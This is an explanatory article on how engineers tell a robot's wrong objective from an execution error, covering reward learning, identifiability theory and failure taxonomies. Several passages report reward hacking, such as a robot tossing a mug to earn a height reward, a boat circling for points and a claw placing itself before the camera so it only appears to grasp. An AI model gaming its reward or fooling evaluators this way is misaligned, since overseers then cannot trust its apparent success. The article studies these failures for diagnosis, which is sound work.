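# Telling a wrong objective from an execution error when a robot fails

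## What can go wrong in a robot, and what each fault calls for

A robot can fail because it pursued the wrong goal or because it pursued the right goal and did not reach it, and the two need different repairs. A gripper with worn finger pads needs new pads, while a robot whose training rewarded the wrong outcome needs a different reward and another round of training, which can take weeks. Much of the research on diagnosing robot failures concerns manipulation, in which a robot arm grasps and moves objects. Diagnosis there has become harder since about 2023, when researchers began to control such arms with single large neural networks whose inner workings are difficult to interpret.

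### From an instruction to a movement

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. It is usually a neural network that learned its behaviour. The *objective* is what engineers built or trained the robot to bring about. They often write it as a *reward function*, which gives behaviour a numerical score. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in a sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug.

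Many policies are trained without a reward function. They learn by imitating *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task, so their objective is only implicit in what the person did. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, imitation is still the default way to adapt a large model to a particular robot. Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts has only recently become practical at scale.

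How easily an engineer can trace a fault depends on how the robot is built. A *modular robot* has separate parts for perception (finding the objects), planning (breaking the task into steps) and control (generating the motion). After a failure, an engineer can check each part's output in the log to see, for example, whether the mug was in the list of objects at the right coordinates and whether the plan contained the right steps. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, credit modular robots with being readable in this way, but note that they usually handle only predefined tasks and take a lot of engineering to adapt.

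A *vision-language-action (VLA) policy* replaces the separate parts with one neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) excludes systems that only choose from ready-made skills. A VLA policy therefore has no list of detected objects to inspect, and often no plan, so an engineer who wants to know whether it detected the mug can judge only from its movements.

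There are partial exceptions. Kadam and Parsa also describe hierarchical models, in which one network writes a subtask in words or draws a path for the gripper, and a separately trained network carries it out. Some single networks write out a plan and the location of objects before they act. A person can read these outputs, but a written plan does not prove that it produced the action.

### One broken mug, five causes

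Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the blue mug on the shelf. The counter holds a blue mug and a green one. A deep shelf hangs on the wall, with a narrow rail for spice jars below it. A minute later the blue mug lies broken on the floor.

The depth camera may have placed the front edge of the shelf three centimetres nearer than it was, so the gripper opened in front of the edge and the mug dropped. This is a *perception error*, in which the robot misidentifies an object or misjudges its position. Even very small errors can make a grasp fail. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested four policies on a two-armed robot and saw grippers close less than a centimetre to one side of a sponge. They attributed such misses mainly to noisy depth readings and drift in where the network located the object.

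The robot may instead have located every object correctly but failed to connect the words to the right things, which is a *grounding error*. It took "the shelf" to mean the spice rail and set the mug there, and the mug tipped off. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a real case in which the instruction was to take the bowl next to a cookie box. An object detector found the candidate bowls correctly, but a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) then selected the bowl next to a ramekin. Grounding errors can be hard to tell from perception errors. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the robot cannot find the object it has to fetch because something hides 40 to 95 per cent of it, the light is dim, or the instruction uses a name missing from the robot's vocabulary. The missing name is a grounding error, although the symptom is the same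 as in dim light.

In another version a stack of plates already fills the shelf. The robot detected the plates, but its plan had no step for moving them, so the arm placed the mug carefully on top of the stack and it slid off. A *planning error* is a wrong, missing or badly ordered step towards the right goal. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes 21.0 per cent of 81 failed runs by a mobile robot to task planning. In many of those the robot already had the skills it needed, and the planner called them for the wrong target or at the wrong stage, often because an early action had changed the scene. (Navigation and the position of the robot's base accounted for 25.9 per cent, and close-up manipulation for the remaining 53.1.)

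A *motor error* is a failure to carry out a correctly chosen movement or grip. For example, a robot may find the right mug and the right shelf and plan the right steps, but drop the mug halfway because its finger pads have worn smooth. The benchmark in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* produces dropped objects by using a weaker grip, an object up to four times its normal mass, or a slippery surface. Motor errors can also start in software. Hochedel and Lalonde adapted an open VLA model to an industrial arm and found that it did well on recorded data but behaved unstably on the real machine. They list coordinate-frame conventions among the causes. If the policy's output and the arm's controller use different directions for "forward", a correct command produces a wrong movement.

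In the last version, nothing malfunctioned. The reward function gave the robot its reward as soon as the mug rose above the height of the shelf, regardless of where it ended up, so the broken mug counts as a success. During training, tossing the mug upward got the reward sooner than placing it carefully, so the policy learned to toss it.

### Two ways for an objective to be wrong

The tossing robot has a *misspecified objective*, meaning its designer wrote the objective down wrongly, so pursuing it well gives the wrong result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers rewarded the boat for its game score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The trained boat circled in a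 lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

A *mislearned objective* is one that the robot inferred wrongly from demonstrations, corrections, preferences or training rewards. Suppose the robot learned its reward for the mug task from people who watched pairs of short clips, filmed from in front of the shelf, and picked the better clip in each pair. From that angle, a mug held in front of the shelf looks like a mug on it. The learned reward would favour holding the mug there, and a robot that then let go would break it. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in a 2017 experiment. A simulated claw was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human judgments of video clips, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp.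 The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that let the judges estimate depth.

This can also happen when the robot doesn't learn from people. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a network that scores robot runs from camera images and an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training the same policy on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed the wrong-drawer rate. Before training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer runs an average score of 0.61, successes 0.64, and all runs together 0.32. This kind of training makes runs that score above average more frequent, so both outcomes became more common. On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent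 over 120 trials per condition, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the simulator.

Luo and colleagues trace the scores to a grounding failure in the reward network, which responds to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction names. A grounding failure in a deployed policy can make a robot fail at one instruction even though the trained objective is sound. But when the failure is in the reward network during training, it becomes part of what the policy learns to do, and rewording the instruction afterwards can't be relied on to remove it.

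A designer can reread a handwritten reward function and notice that it omits where the mug ends up, but a mislearned objective is stored in a network's weights, so people can detect it only from what the network scores highly or what the robot does.

### Which goal the robot pursued, and where the fault lay

Knowing which goal a robot pursued on a given occasion isn't enough to identify which part of the system was at fault. A robot can pursue the wrong goal even though its objective is correct, or fail because of a wrong objective while pursuing the right goal.

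| Where the fault lay | Right goal, not reached (*execution error*) | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The depth reading is off, and the mug drops short of the shelf | In dim light the green mug registers as blue, and the robot fetches it |
| Grounding | Only alongside another fault | "The shelf" attaches to the spice rail |
| Planning | No step for moving the plates | The plan calls the grasping skill for the green mug |
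| Motor | The finger pads slip | Only alongside another fault |
| Objective | Only alongside another fault | The reward is for height, so the robot tosses the mug |

Perception faults matter most for repair. A robot asked for a different mug may carry the green one to the shelf because it misidentified the mug in poor light, even though its objective (put the requested object in the requested place) is sound. Better lighting would then fix the error without retraining. Pursuing the wrong goal once is therefore weak evidence of a wrong objective.

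*FIT-MAC* describes one failure of each kind. The robot that chose the bowl next to the ramekin had the wrong objective but grasped the bowl competently. Another robot, told to take the bowl next to the ramekin, identified it correctly but repeatedly failed to grasp it. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Misunderstanding an instruction or misidentifying an object leads to the wrong goal, while a gripper that slips after the model has correctly predicted how the object should move is an execution failure. Not all published schemes classify failures this way, and *Guardian* (2025), for example, counts handling the wrong object as a planning error.

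Both kinds of fault can also occur in a single run. A robot that picks up the green mug and drops it has both a wrong goal and a bad grip. New finger pads would fix the grip, but the robot would still deliver the wrong mug.

### Repairs and what they cost

Repairing a fault can take anything from one sentence to thousands of robot runs. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of three household tasks and 200 for folding shorts. Training on them took a few hours for the smallest policy and about 21 days for each of the two slowest. Kadam and Parsa report that several works needed only about 50 demonstrations to adapt a policy to a new task. A new reward takes more robot runs. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a single training run took 5,040 simulated attempts, though checking a reward beforehand took only 120 to 512. Figures for simpler repairs are scarce. Domae and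 colleagues reviewed nine groups of published systems and could not identify the setup or calibration conditions in enough detail for three of them.

| Cause | Usual repair | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Recalibrate the camera, improve the light, add a camera view | Setup work, with no retraining if the network handles good images well |
| Grounding error | Rephrase the instruction; if that fails, add demonstrations with varied wording | One sentence, or some 50 to 200 demonstrations plus training |
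| Planning error | Change the planner, or have it check progress after each step | Software work, with no new movement data where the skills already exist |
| Motor error | Replace the pads or gripper, correct the control settings, or add demonstrations | A spare part and recalibration, or some 50 to 200 demonstrations plus training |
| Misspecified objective | Rewrite the reward function and train again | Thousands of runs for each training run |
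| Mislearned objective | Gather better judgments or correct the learned reward, then train again | A few hundred runs to check the new reward, then thousands to train |

These figures come from different robots and tasks, so they show only orders of magnitude. They also apply only if the repair addresses the right cause.

For a VLA policy, several rows of the table tend to merge, because one network handles seeing, reading and moving, and the usual remedy for faults in all three is more demonstrations. In a modular robot, an engineer can replace the object detector and leave the rest alone. Which demonstrations a VLA policy needs still depends on the cause. For misread instructions, Zhang and colleagues recommend more varied wording and contrasting examples. For missed grasps, they recommend demonstrations that include small alignment movements and force correction before the gripper closes.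 Simply collecting more demonstrations is a poor substitute. When they doubled the demonstrations for folding shorts from 100 to 200, one policy went from no successes to 52 per cent, but the other three stayed at zero.

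## Why watching the robot does not settle the cause

Watching a robot fail more times often isn't enough to find the cause. What a robot does depends on both its objective and how competently it pursues that objective, and an observer sees only the combined result. A robot that aims 5 cm to the left of a mark and hits its target puts the mug in the same place as one that aims at the mark and misses by 5 cm to the left. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that two or more explanations predict the same observations, so collecting more of those observations can't separate them.

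### Many objectives for one behaviour

Most of the theory comes from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Engineers mostly apply it to people demonstrating a task, but the mathematics covers any agent, including a robot under diagnosis. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several reward functions can have the same best policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the difficulty with the formula π = f(β, r, p), where an agent's policy π follows from its reward r, its beliefs p about what each action leads to, and the rate β at which it discounts later rewards. Finding the objective means inverting f, which has no unique answer without further restrictions.

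Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious case. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number to each state, then change the reward for each step by adding the discounted number of the next state and subtracting the number of the current state. Along any route, these changes cancel except for the number of the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. No method that uses only recorded behaviour can tell the old reward function from the new one. This hardly matters in the environment where the behaviour was recorded, because both reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order.

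Not knowing how competent the agent is adds another ambiguity. In a common model of imperfect decision-makers, the chance of choosing an action depends on its value divided by a "temperature", which measures how random the choices are. Doubling every value and the temperature leaves these chances unchanged. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out, a highly rational player in a low-stakes game therefore behaves exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes game. In this model, only the size of the rewards is in doubt. If errors need not be random, an observer can't even tell which outcomes the agent prefers.

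### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A robot's planner in this sense would include its camera, motion control and gripper as well as its planning software. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, the paper assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and can predict every action.

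Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy. For any policy π, a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π is compatible with all of them. A robot that tosses mugs could therefore have a flawless objective and machinery that tosses mugs whatever the objective is. Someone who optimises one of the fitting reward functions can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible choice would produce.

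An explanation in which the planner ignores its input looks contrived, and the usual way to rule out such explanations is to prefer the simplest one that fits the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

1. Any pair that fits already contains the policy, because applying p to R produces π. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
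2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs π by rote. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for exactly the action it takes in each situation, and always takes the best-paid action, so it never makes a mistake. In a third, the agent loses a point for everything it does and always picks the worst action. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of these.
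3. The pair that a sensible person would endorse is probably much longer. It has to specify how strongly each bias acts and in which circumstances, and people disagree about this between cultures and even with their own earlier judgments. The policy alone doesn't settle these choices, so the program has to state them separately.

Preferring simpler pairs therefore favours the three absurd pairs over the true one. A rule that excluded those three would still allow a pair that negates the true reward and reverses the true planner. This pair produces the same behaviour as the true one and is about as long. For a robot that reliably delivers mugs, it describes a robot that aims to keep mugs off the shelf and fails every time.

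The third step is a conjecture that rests on qualitative arguments. The second assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could devise a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. But neither counting a program's running time as well as its length nor watching the agent in more environments restores the case for simplicity.

The argument covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls. In one program for Alice, she estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls to make money. In another, she judges from her opponent Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose, and calls to flatter him by letting him win. Reading the program would show which Alice is playing, provided the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents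 that. An engineer can do the same with the log of a modular robot, but often not with a VLA policy.

### What extra information can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer can make progress, but only with *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly competent behaviour. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Some assumptions about robots are uncontroversial, such as that a kitchen robot is not trying to keep mugs off shelves.

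Most IRL methods assume *noisy rationality*, in which the agent chooses better actions more often and errs at random. A more accurate assumption about how the agent errs can make its errors informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who could go towards either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about which is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several works in which explicitly learning a person's suboptimality improved the inferred reward.

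Another approach is to watch the agent on a task whose goal is already clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is fixed, an observer can infer the server's beliefs from the server's behaviour. Similarly, an engineer can command a robot's gripper to a point measured with a ruler. Any miss is then an execution error, and the engineer can subtract it from the misses in the disputed task, as long as the arm errs the same way in both. This is harder with people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) learned the model of human error and the reward in separate steps, and Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this approach met significant practical challenges.

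New evidence helps only if it is of a different kind. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of options. It proves that any candidate reward fits the same choices if people's attention and default habits can vary, so neither more choices of the same sort nor a larger network can recover the true reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments does determine its rewards, up to a constant. That proof assumes a particular form of noisy rationality, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend asking people questions chosen to separate their preferences from noise.

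An engineer can plan around any ambiguity that remains. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the data and choose the action that does best under the least favourable one. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but it doesn't identify the faulty part.

### How accurate the assumption about competence must be

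Since the observer has to assume something about the agent's competence, it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred objective is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard assumptions. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any departure from that assumption can make the inferred objective wrong. Assuming noisy rationality leaves more room for error. In its usual form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β (here an inverse temperature) controls how reliably the agent picks better actions. The inferred reward then has the right best policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong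 only about β.

Both assumptions fail if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or about what the actions do. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Any mistake about either, however small, can lead to an error of about 0.5, where the inferred and true rewards have almost nothing in common.

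These are worst cases, and other results are more encouraging. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, deliberately chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the human. Skalse and Abate object that one of those assumptions, a unique best-fitting reward, fails in most real cases. They also accept that their own negative results may weaken if the observer can rule out many reward functions beforehand. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a demonstrator who is noisier than assumed only rescales the reward. The demonstrator's loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch adds little loss.

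An observer can misjudge how random a robot's choices are with little effect on what they infer about its objective. But if they misjudge what the robot's commands do, they may infer the wrong objective altogether. This can happen when the robot's arm is miscalibrated, because its commands then don't do what the observer expects.

### Five centimetres to the left

Suppose the robot now has to put the mug on a mark in the middle of a low shelf on a table. The shelf is open at the front and back, and one end is red so that the robot can tell which way the shelf faces. In all ten trials the mug lands left of the mark, by 5 cm on average with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The standard error of the average is 1/√10, or about 0.3 cm, so the offset is too large to be chance.

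Count distances to the right as positive, and let g be the error in the learned target and a the error of the arm. Each trial then measures

landing error = g + a + random scatter.

The ten trials show that g + a is about −5. Any set of ten landings has the same probability whether the target was learned 5 cm off (g = −5, a = 0), the arm is miscalibrated by 5 cm (g = 0, a = −5), or both errors contribute (for example, g = −2, a = −3). A thousand trials would shrink the uncertainty in the sum to 0.03 cm but would not help separate g from a.

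The engineer can separate them by moving the robot's base to the opposite side of the table, facing the shelf. If the target is wrong relative to the shelf, the mug still lands at −5. If the arm errs to its own left, the mug now lands at +5. These predictions are 10 cm apart and the scatter is 1 cm, so even one trial would nearly settle the cause. A quarter turn around the table also works, with predictions about 7 cm apart. If both errors are present, the mug's average position after the move to the opposite side is g − a. If that average is +1, then g is half the sum of the two averages, (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, and a is half their difference, (−5 − 1)/2 = −3.

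Moving the base round the table separates a wrong target from a motor error only if the learned target is fixed to the shelf and the motor error to the arm. If the shelf never moved relative to the robot during training, the policy may have learned a target in the robot's own frame, such as "60 cm ahead and 5 cm to the left". That target moves with the base, so the mug lands at +5, as it would if the arm were at fault. Conversely, if a wall-mounted camera places everything 5 cm too far left in the room, the offset stays put when the robot moves, so a perception error looks like a wrong target. Two more moves, sliding the base 10 cm to the right without turning it and turning the shelf end to end, separate these cases.

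| Cause | Start | Base on opposite side | Base 10 cm to the right | Shelf turned round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target learned off, relative to the shelf | −5 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Arm errs to its own left | −5 | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Target learned off, relative to the base | −5 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Wall camera reads too far left | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each row has a different pattern, but the table applies only to failures with a single cause and a constant offset. If the fault is in the joint at the base of the arm, a 5 cm miss at a reach of 60 cm corresponds to an angular error of just under 5 degrees, which would cause a miss of only 3.3 cm at 40 cm. Comparing near and far targets would reveal this difference. A VLA policy trained only on views of the shelf from one side may also fail completely from the other, and then the test is inconclusive.

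### Steady errors and scattered errors

A steady error can come from the arm as well as from a wrong objective. Treating steady errors as a sign of a wrong objective and scattered ones as a sign of poor execution assumes that a clumsy robot misses in all directions, so its average shows where it was aiming. This is noisy rationality again, and applied to the ten mugs it puts the goal 5 cm to the left of the mark without considering the arm. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about people, whose repeated mistakes mislead a method that expects only random ones.

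Many motor errors push every attempt the same way, including those caused by a bent finger, a joint with the wrong zero point or the mismatched coordinate conventions that Hochedel and Lalonde listed. Wrong objectives can also produce scatter. If a mug anywhere on a 20 cm stretch of shelf satisfies the learned reward, a robot with perfect control may spread its mugs evenly over that stretch, with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm. Wrong objectives also don't always show up in every run. The arm that Luo and colleagues trained on a mislearned reward opened the wrong drawer only some of the time.

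A steady error is still some evidence of a wrong objective. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten wrong objectives produce steady errors and four in ten motor faults do. Seeing a steady error then multiplies the odds of a wrong objective over a motor fault by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If motor faults were five times as common as wrong objectives, a motor fault would still be more than twice as likely, and retraining the reward on this evidence would usually be a mistake.

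### How people read robot failures unaided

People who watch a robot fail form an opinion about the cause without any of these tests. Psychologists who study how people judge each other distinguish lack of ability, which people see as beyond a person's control, from lack of effort, which they see as controllable and therefore blameworthy. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) applied this distinction to NAO, a small humanoid robot. The distinction corresponds only loosely to the one between execution errors and wrong objectives, but the study's videos come close to showing the latter. In one scenario, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. In the lack-of-ability version, the giraffe slipped from its hands on the way, and in the lack-of-effort version, the robot grasped it properly and threw it away.

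Sixty-three participants from a university population watched seven such scenarios online and answered questions on scales from 1 to 5. Of these participants, 31 saw the ability version and 32 saw the effort version. The table gives the average ratings that differed significantly.

| Rating | Lack of ability | Lack of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (control over the situation, making its own decisions) | 2.12 | 2.80 |
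| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |

Participants who saw the robot throw things away attributed more agency to it and blamed it more, but even their ratings were below the middle of the scale. The groups didn't differ in anger, sympathy, or willingness to help the robot or let it try again.

The study shows that a short video can change how people judge a robot, but it doesn't show that they judge the cause correctly. The researchers staged both kinds of failure, so there was no real slip or refusal for participants to detect. They also designed each video to suggest one interpretation but didn't separately check that viewers interpreted it that way. Predictability could also explain the differences in judgment. Participants found the throwing robot less predictable, and when the researchers controlled for this, the difference in perceived agency shrank and the differences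 in blame and disappointment disappeared.

Unaided judgments may also depend on things unrelated to the cause. Van der Woerdt and Haselager cite experiments in which people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for the same norm-violating decision, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot much less.

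## Sorting failures into categories that observers agree on

The people who watched the NAO videos had no shared list of possible causes and no rules for choosing between them. Researchers who compare robot failures usually draw up such a list first, so that several people can label the same run and check whether they agree. Many published lists are hard to use for diagnosis because they mix causes with symptoms. For example, a dropped mug is a symptom that can be caused by worn finger pads, a bad depth reading or a reward for height.

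Several robotics taxonomies describe a chain from fault to error to failure. In an example from *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, an overexposed camera image (the fault) makes the detector miss a white glue bottle (the error), so the bottle is missing from the robot's record of sorted objects (the failure). Adding the bottle to the record by hand would correct that run, but the detector would probably miss the next white object too.

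### The older schemes

Early schemes for classifying robot failures came from vehicles used in the field. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle in search and rescue or military use, including the response to the World Trade Center attack. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found that the most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors (the parts with which a robot acts on its surroundings). It also divided human failures into slips and mistakes, and found slips more common. In the psychology of human error, a slip is a right intention carried out badly and a mistake is a wrong intention. The scheme therefore separated wrong goals from poor execution, but only for the people involved.

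Later work paid more attention to users. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviewed 52 studies of how robots communicate failures and how failures affect people's view of the robots. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes a division into technical failures, such as broken hardware or software errors, and interaction failures, which come from ambiguities in the robot's interactions with people or its environment. A robot that tosses mugs because of a badly written reward doesn't clearly fit either group, since its hardware works and nobody gave it an ambiguous instruction.

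### Categories made by spoiling good runs

Many recent category schemes are used to train networks to detect failures, which takes thousands of labelled examples. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) generated its examples by introducing seven kinds of failure into successful simulated runs. The gripper may reach the right position but not close, or close and then loosen while moving. It may stop at an offset, arrive at the wrong angle, or not turn at all. The robot may also do things in the wrong order, such as moving a cube towards a drawer before opening it, or handle the wrong object, such as a green cup instead of a red one.

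These categories describe movements, which are symptoms of a failure's cause. An offset gets the same label whether the camera misplaces the object, the arm is miscalibrated or the policy learned a target 5 cm to the left. An engineer looking at a real offset doesn't know which of these caused it, whereas Duan and colleagues know the cause of every failure in their dataset because they introduced it themselves, by shifting a position or leaving out the command to close the gripper.

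Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, object that six of the seven categories are control errors, meaning low-level mistakes of movement, and that only the wrong-object category concerns the instruction. They add a category called semantic misalignment for competent behaviour that doesn't match the instruction, which can include handling the right object in the wrong way. To make examples, they kept good demonstrations and changed only the instructions. For instance, they paired a run in which the robot turns a pink block to the right with an instruction to turn it to the left.

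Grislain and colleagues' criticism is fair, although the count of six is debatable, since moving the cube before opening the drawer looks more like a planning error. Their own category, semantic misalignment, has a different weakness. They define it as a failure to connect the instruction with what the robot sees and does, but the people who steered the robot in those demonstrations understood their instructions, and only the text changed afterwards. The label therefore shows that the instruction and the behavior don't match, but not why. A robot that opened the wrong drawer would get this label whether it was trained on a mislearned reward, like Luo and colleagues' arm, or misread the word "middle".

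*Guardian* divides failures by the stage at which they appear. Planning failures include a wrong order, a missing step and contradictory steps, while execution failures include a gripper that doesn't close and an imprecise grasp. Handling the wrong object appears in both groups. When a robot asked for the blue mug takes the green one, the failure belongs to planning if the written plan names the green mug and to execution if it names the blue one. This works well for a robot that writes out a plan, but a VLA policy often has no written plan to check.

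Invented failures may not resemble real ones. *Guardian* checks this with a policy run on 92 simulated tasks. Three failed runs of each task, labelled by hand, showed a mix of categories similar to that of the invented failures. That policy had a separate planner, so the check provides little evidence about policies without one.

### Categories drawn from real failures

Zhang and colleagues replayed the logs and videos of their failed trials and gave each trial one label, based on the earliest error that led to the failure. Task-level failures are visible in the robot's behaviour, while model-level failures lie in the network's perception, timing, language understanding or ability to generalise. Of 180 labelled cases, about 75 per cent were task-level and 25 per cent model-level.

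The task-level and model-level categories overlap. Missed grasps, a task-level category, made up 32 per cent of the cases, and perception misalignment, a model-level category, made up 9 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues blame missed grasps mainly on perception, so many of the 32 per cent are probably perception errors too. The 75 per cent therefore can't be read as the share of failures caused by poor movement. They concede that many of the scenes are "difficult to attribute to a single root cause". They mention repeated cross-checks between annotators but don't report how often the annotators agreed.

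In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a robot told to put the sponge in the pot began its dish-cleaning routine instead. They classify this as a failure to follow the instruction and trace it to habits from the training data. Someone diagnosing the failure could reasonably ask whether the policy misinterpreted the instruction or had learned to clean dishes whenever a sponge was in view.

Domae and colleagues come closest to a list of causes, with four groups covering semantics and perception, robot data and interfaces, correspondence between robot bodies, and execution on the target robot. A mismatch between a policy's output and the arm's control rate belongs to the second group, and a grasp point outside the arm's reach belongs to the third. A failure can also have a secondary cause. When a gripper slips, the primary cause is execution, but a secondary cause may be that the model did not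 account for how the new gripper makes contact. The scheme is meant for policies transferred from one robot to another, so it leaves out faults unrelated to the transfer.

### When a symptom stands in for a cause

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, show what can happen when researchers read causes directly from symptoms. They tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm, with 20 trials of each policy on each of four tasks. They sorted the failures into four types:

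- grasp instability, in which the robot fails to get or keep a firm grip;
- repetition loops, in which it repeats movements without progress;
- state mismatch, in which it acts on a wrong assumption about the situation;
- precision misalignment, in which it does everything right except the final positioning.

They then counted state mismatch as semantic failure and averaged the rates of grasp instability and repetition loops to measure execution failure.

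Their example of state mismatch is a robot that goes on to transport an object after failing to grasp it. That robot had the right goal and interpreted the instruction correctly, but it missed the object and didn't detect that it had. Someone who took the "semantic" label literally might collect demonstrations with more varied wording, when the robot needs a better grasp or a check that it is holding something.

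The labels also overlap almost completely. Yu and Qiu state that each failed trial gets a single primary label, but the percentages for the ACT policy add up to 300, or three labels per failure. When packing snacks into a box, the four policies failed 59 times, and every failure was labeled with grasp instability, repetition loop and state mismatch. Counts like these can't distinguish semantic failures from execution failures.

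Another task was to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others. The scheme has no separate category for picking up a block of the wrong colour, which would have been the clearest sign of a wrong goal. The best policy overall failed this task 18 times, and every failure counts as grasp instability. Some of those unstable grasps may have been on the wrong block.

### No category for a wrong objective

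None of these schemes has a category for a wrong objective, and neither does *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. Observers using them would label a failure caused by a wrong objective as a fault in another part of the system.

| Scheme | What the categories name | Likely label for a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Symptoms | Wrong target object, or an offset |
| Grislain and colleagues | A mismatch with the instruction | Semantic misalignment |
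| *Guardian* | The stage at which the failure appears | Wrong object or wrong placement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Symptoms and causes in one list | Failure to follow the instruction |
| Domae and colleagues | Causes, some of them specific to transfer | Semantics and perception |
| Yu and Qiu | Symptoms, read as causes | State mismatch |
| *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* | The stage at which the failure appears | Task planning |

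The main reason is that a benchmark supplies both the task and the test of success, and researchers treat both as correct. A run is a failure if it doesn't pass the test. If the test for the mug task only checked that the mug had risen above the shelf, the tossing robot would pass every time, and its runs would never reach the people who label failures. Researchers who make failures by spoiling successful runs also start from behaviour with the right goal. To produce a failure with a wrong objective, they would have to train a policy on a bad reward, which takes far more work than altering a recorded run.

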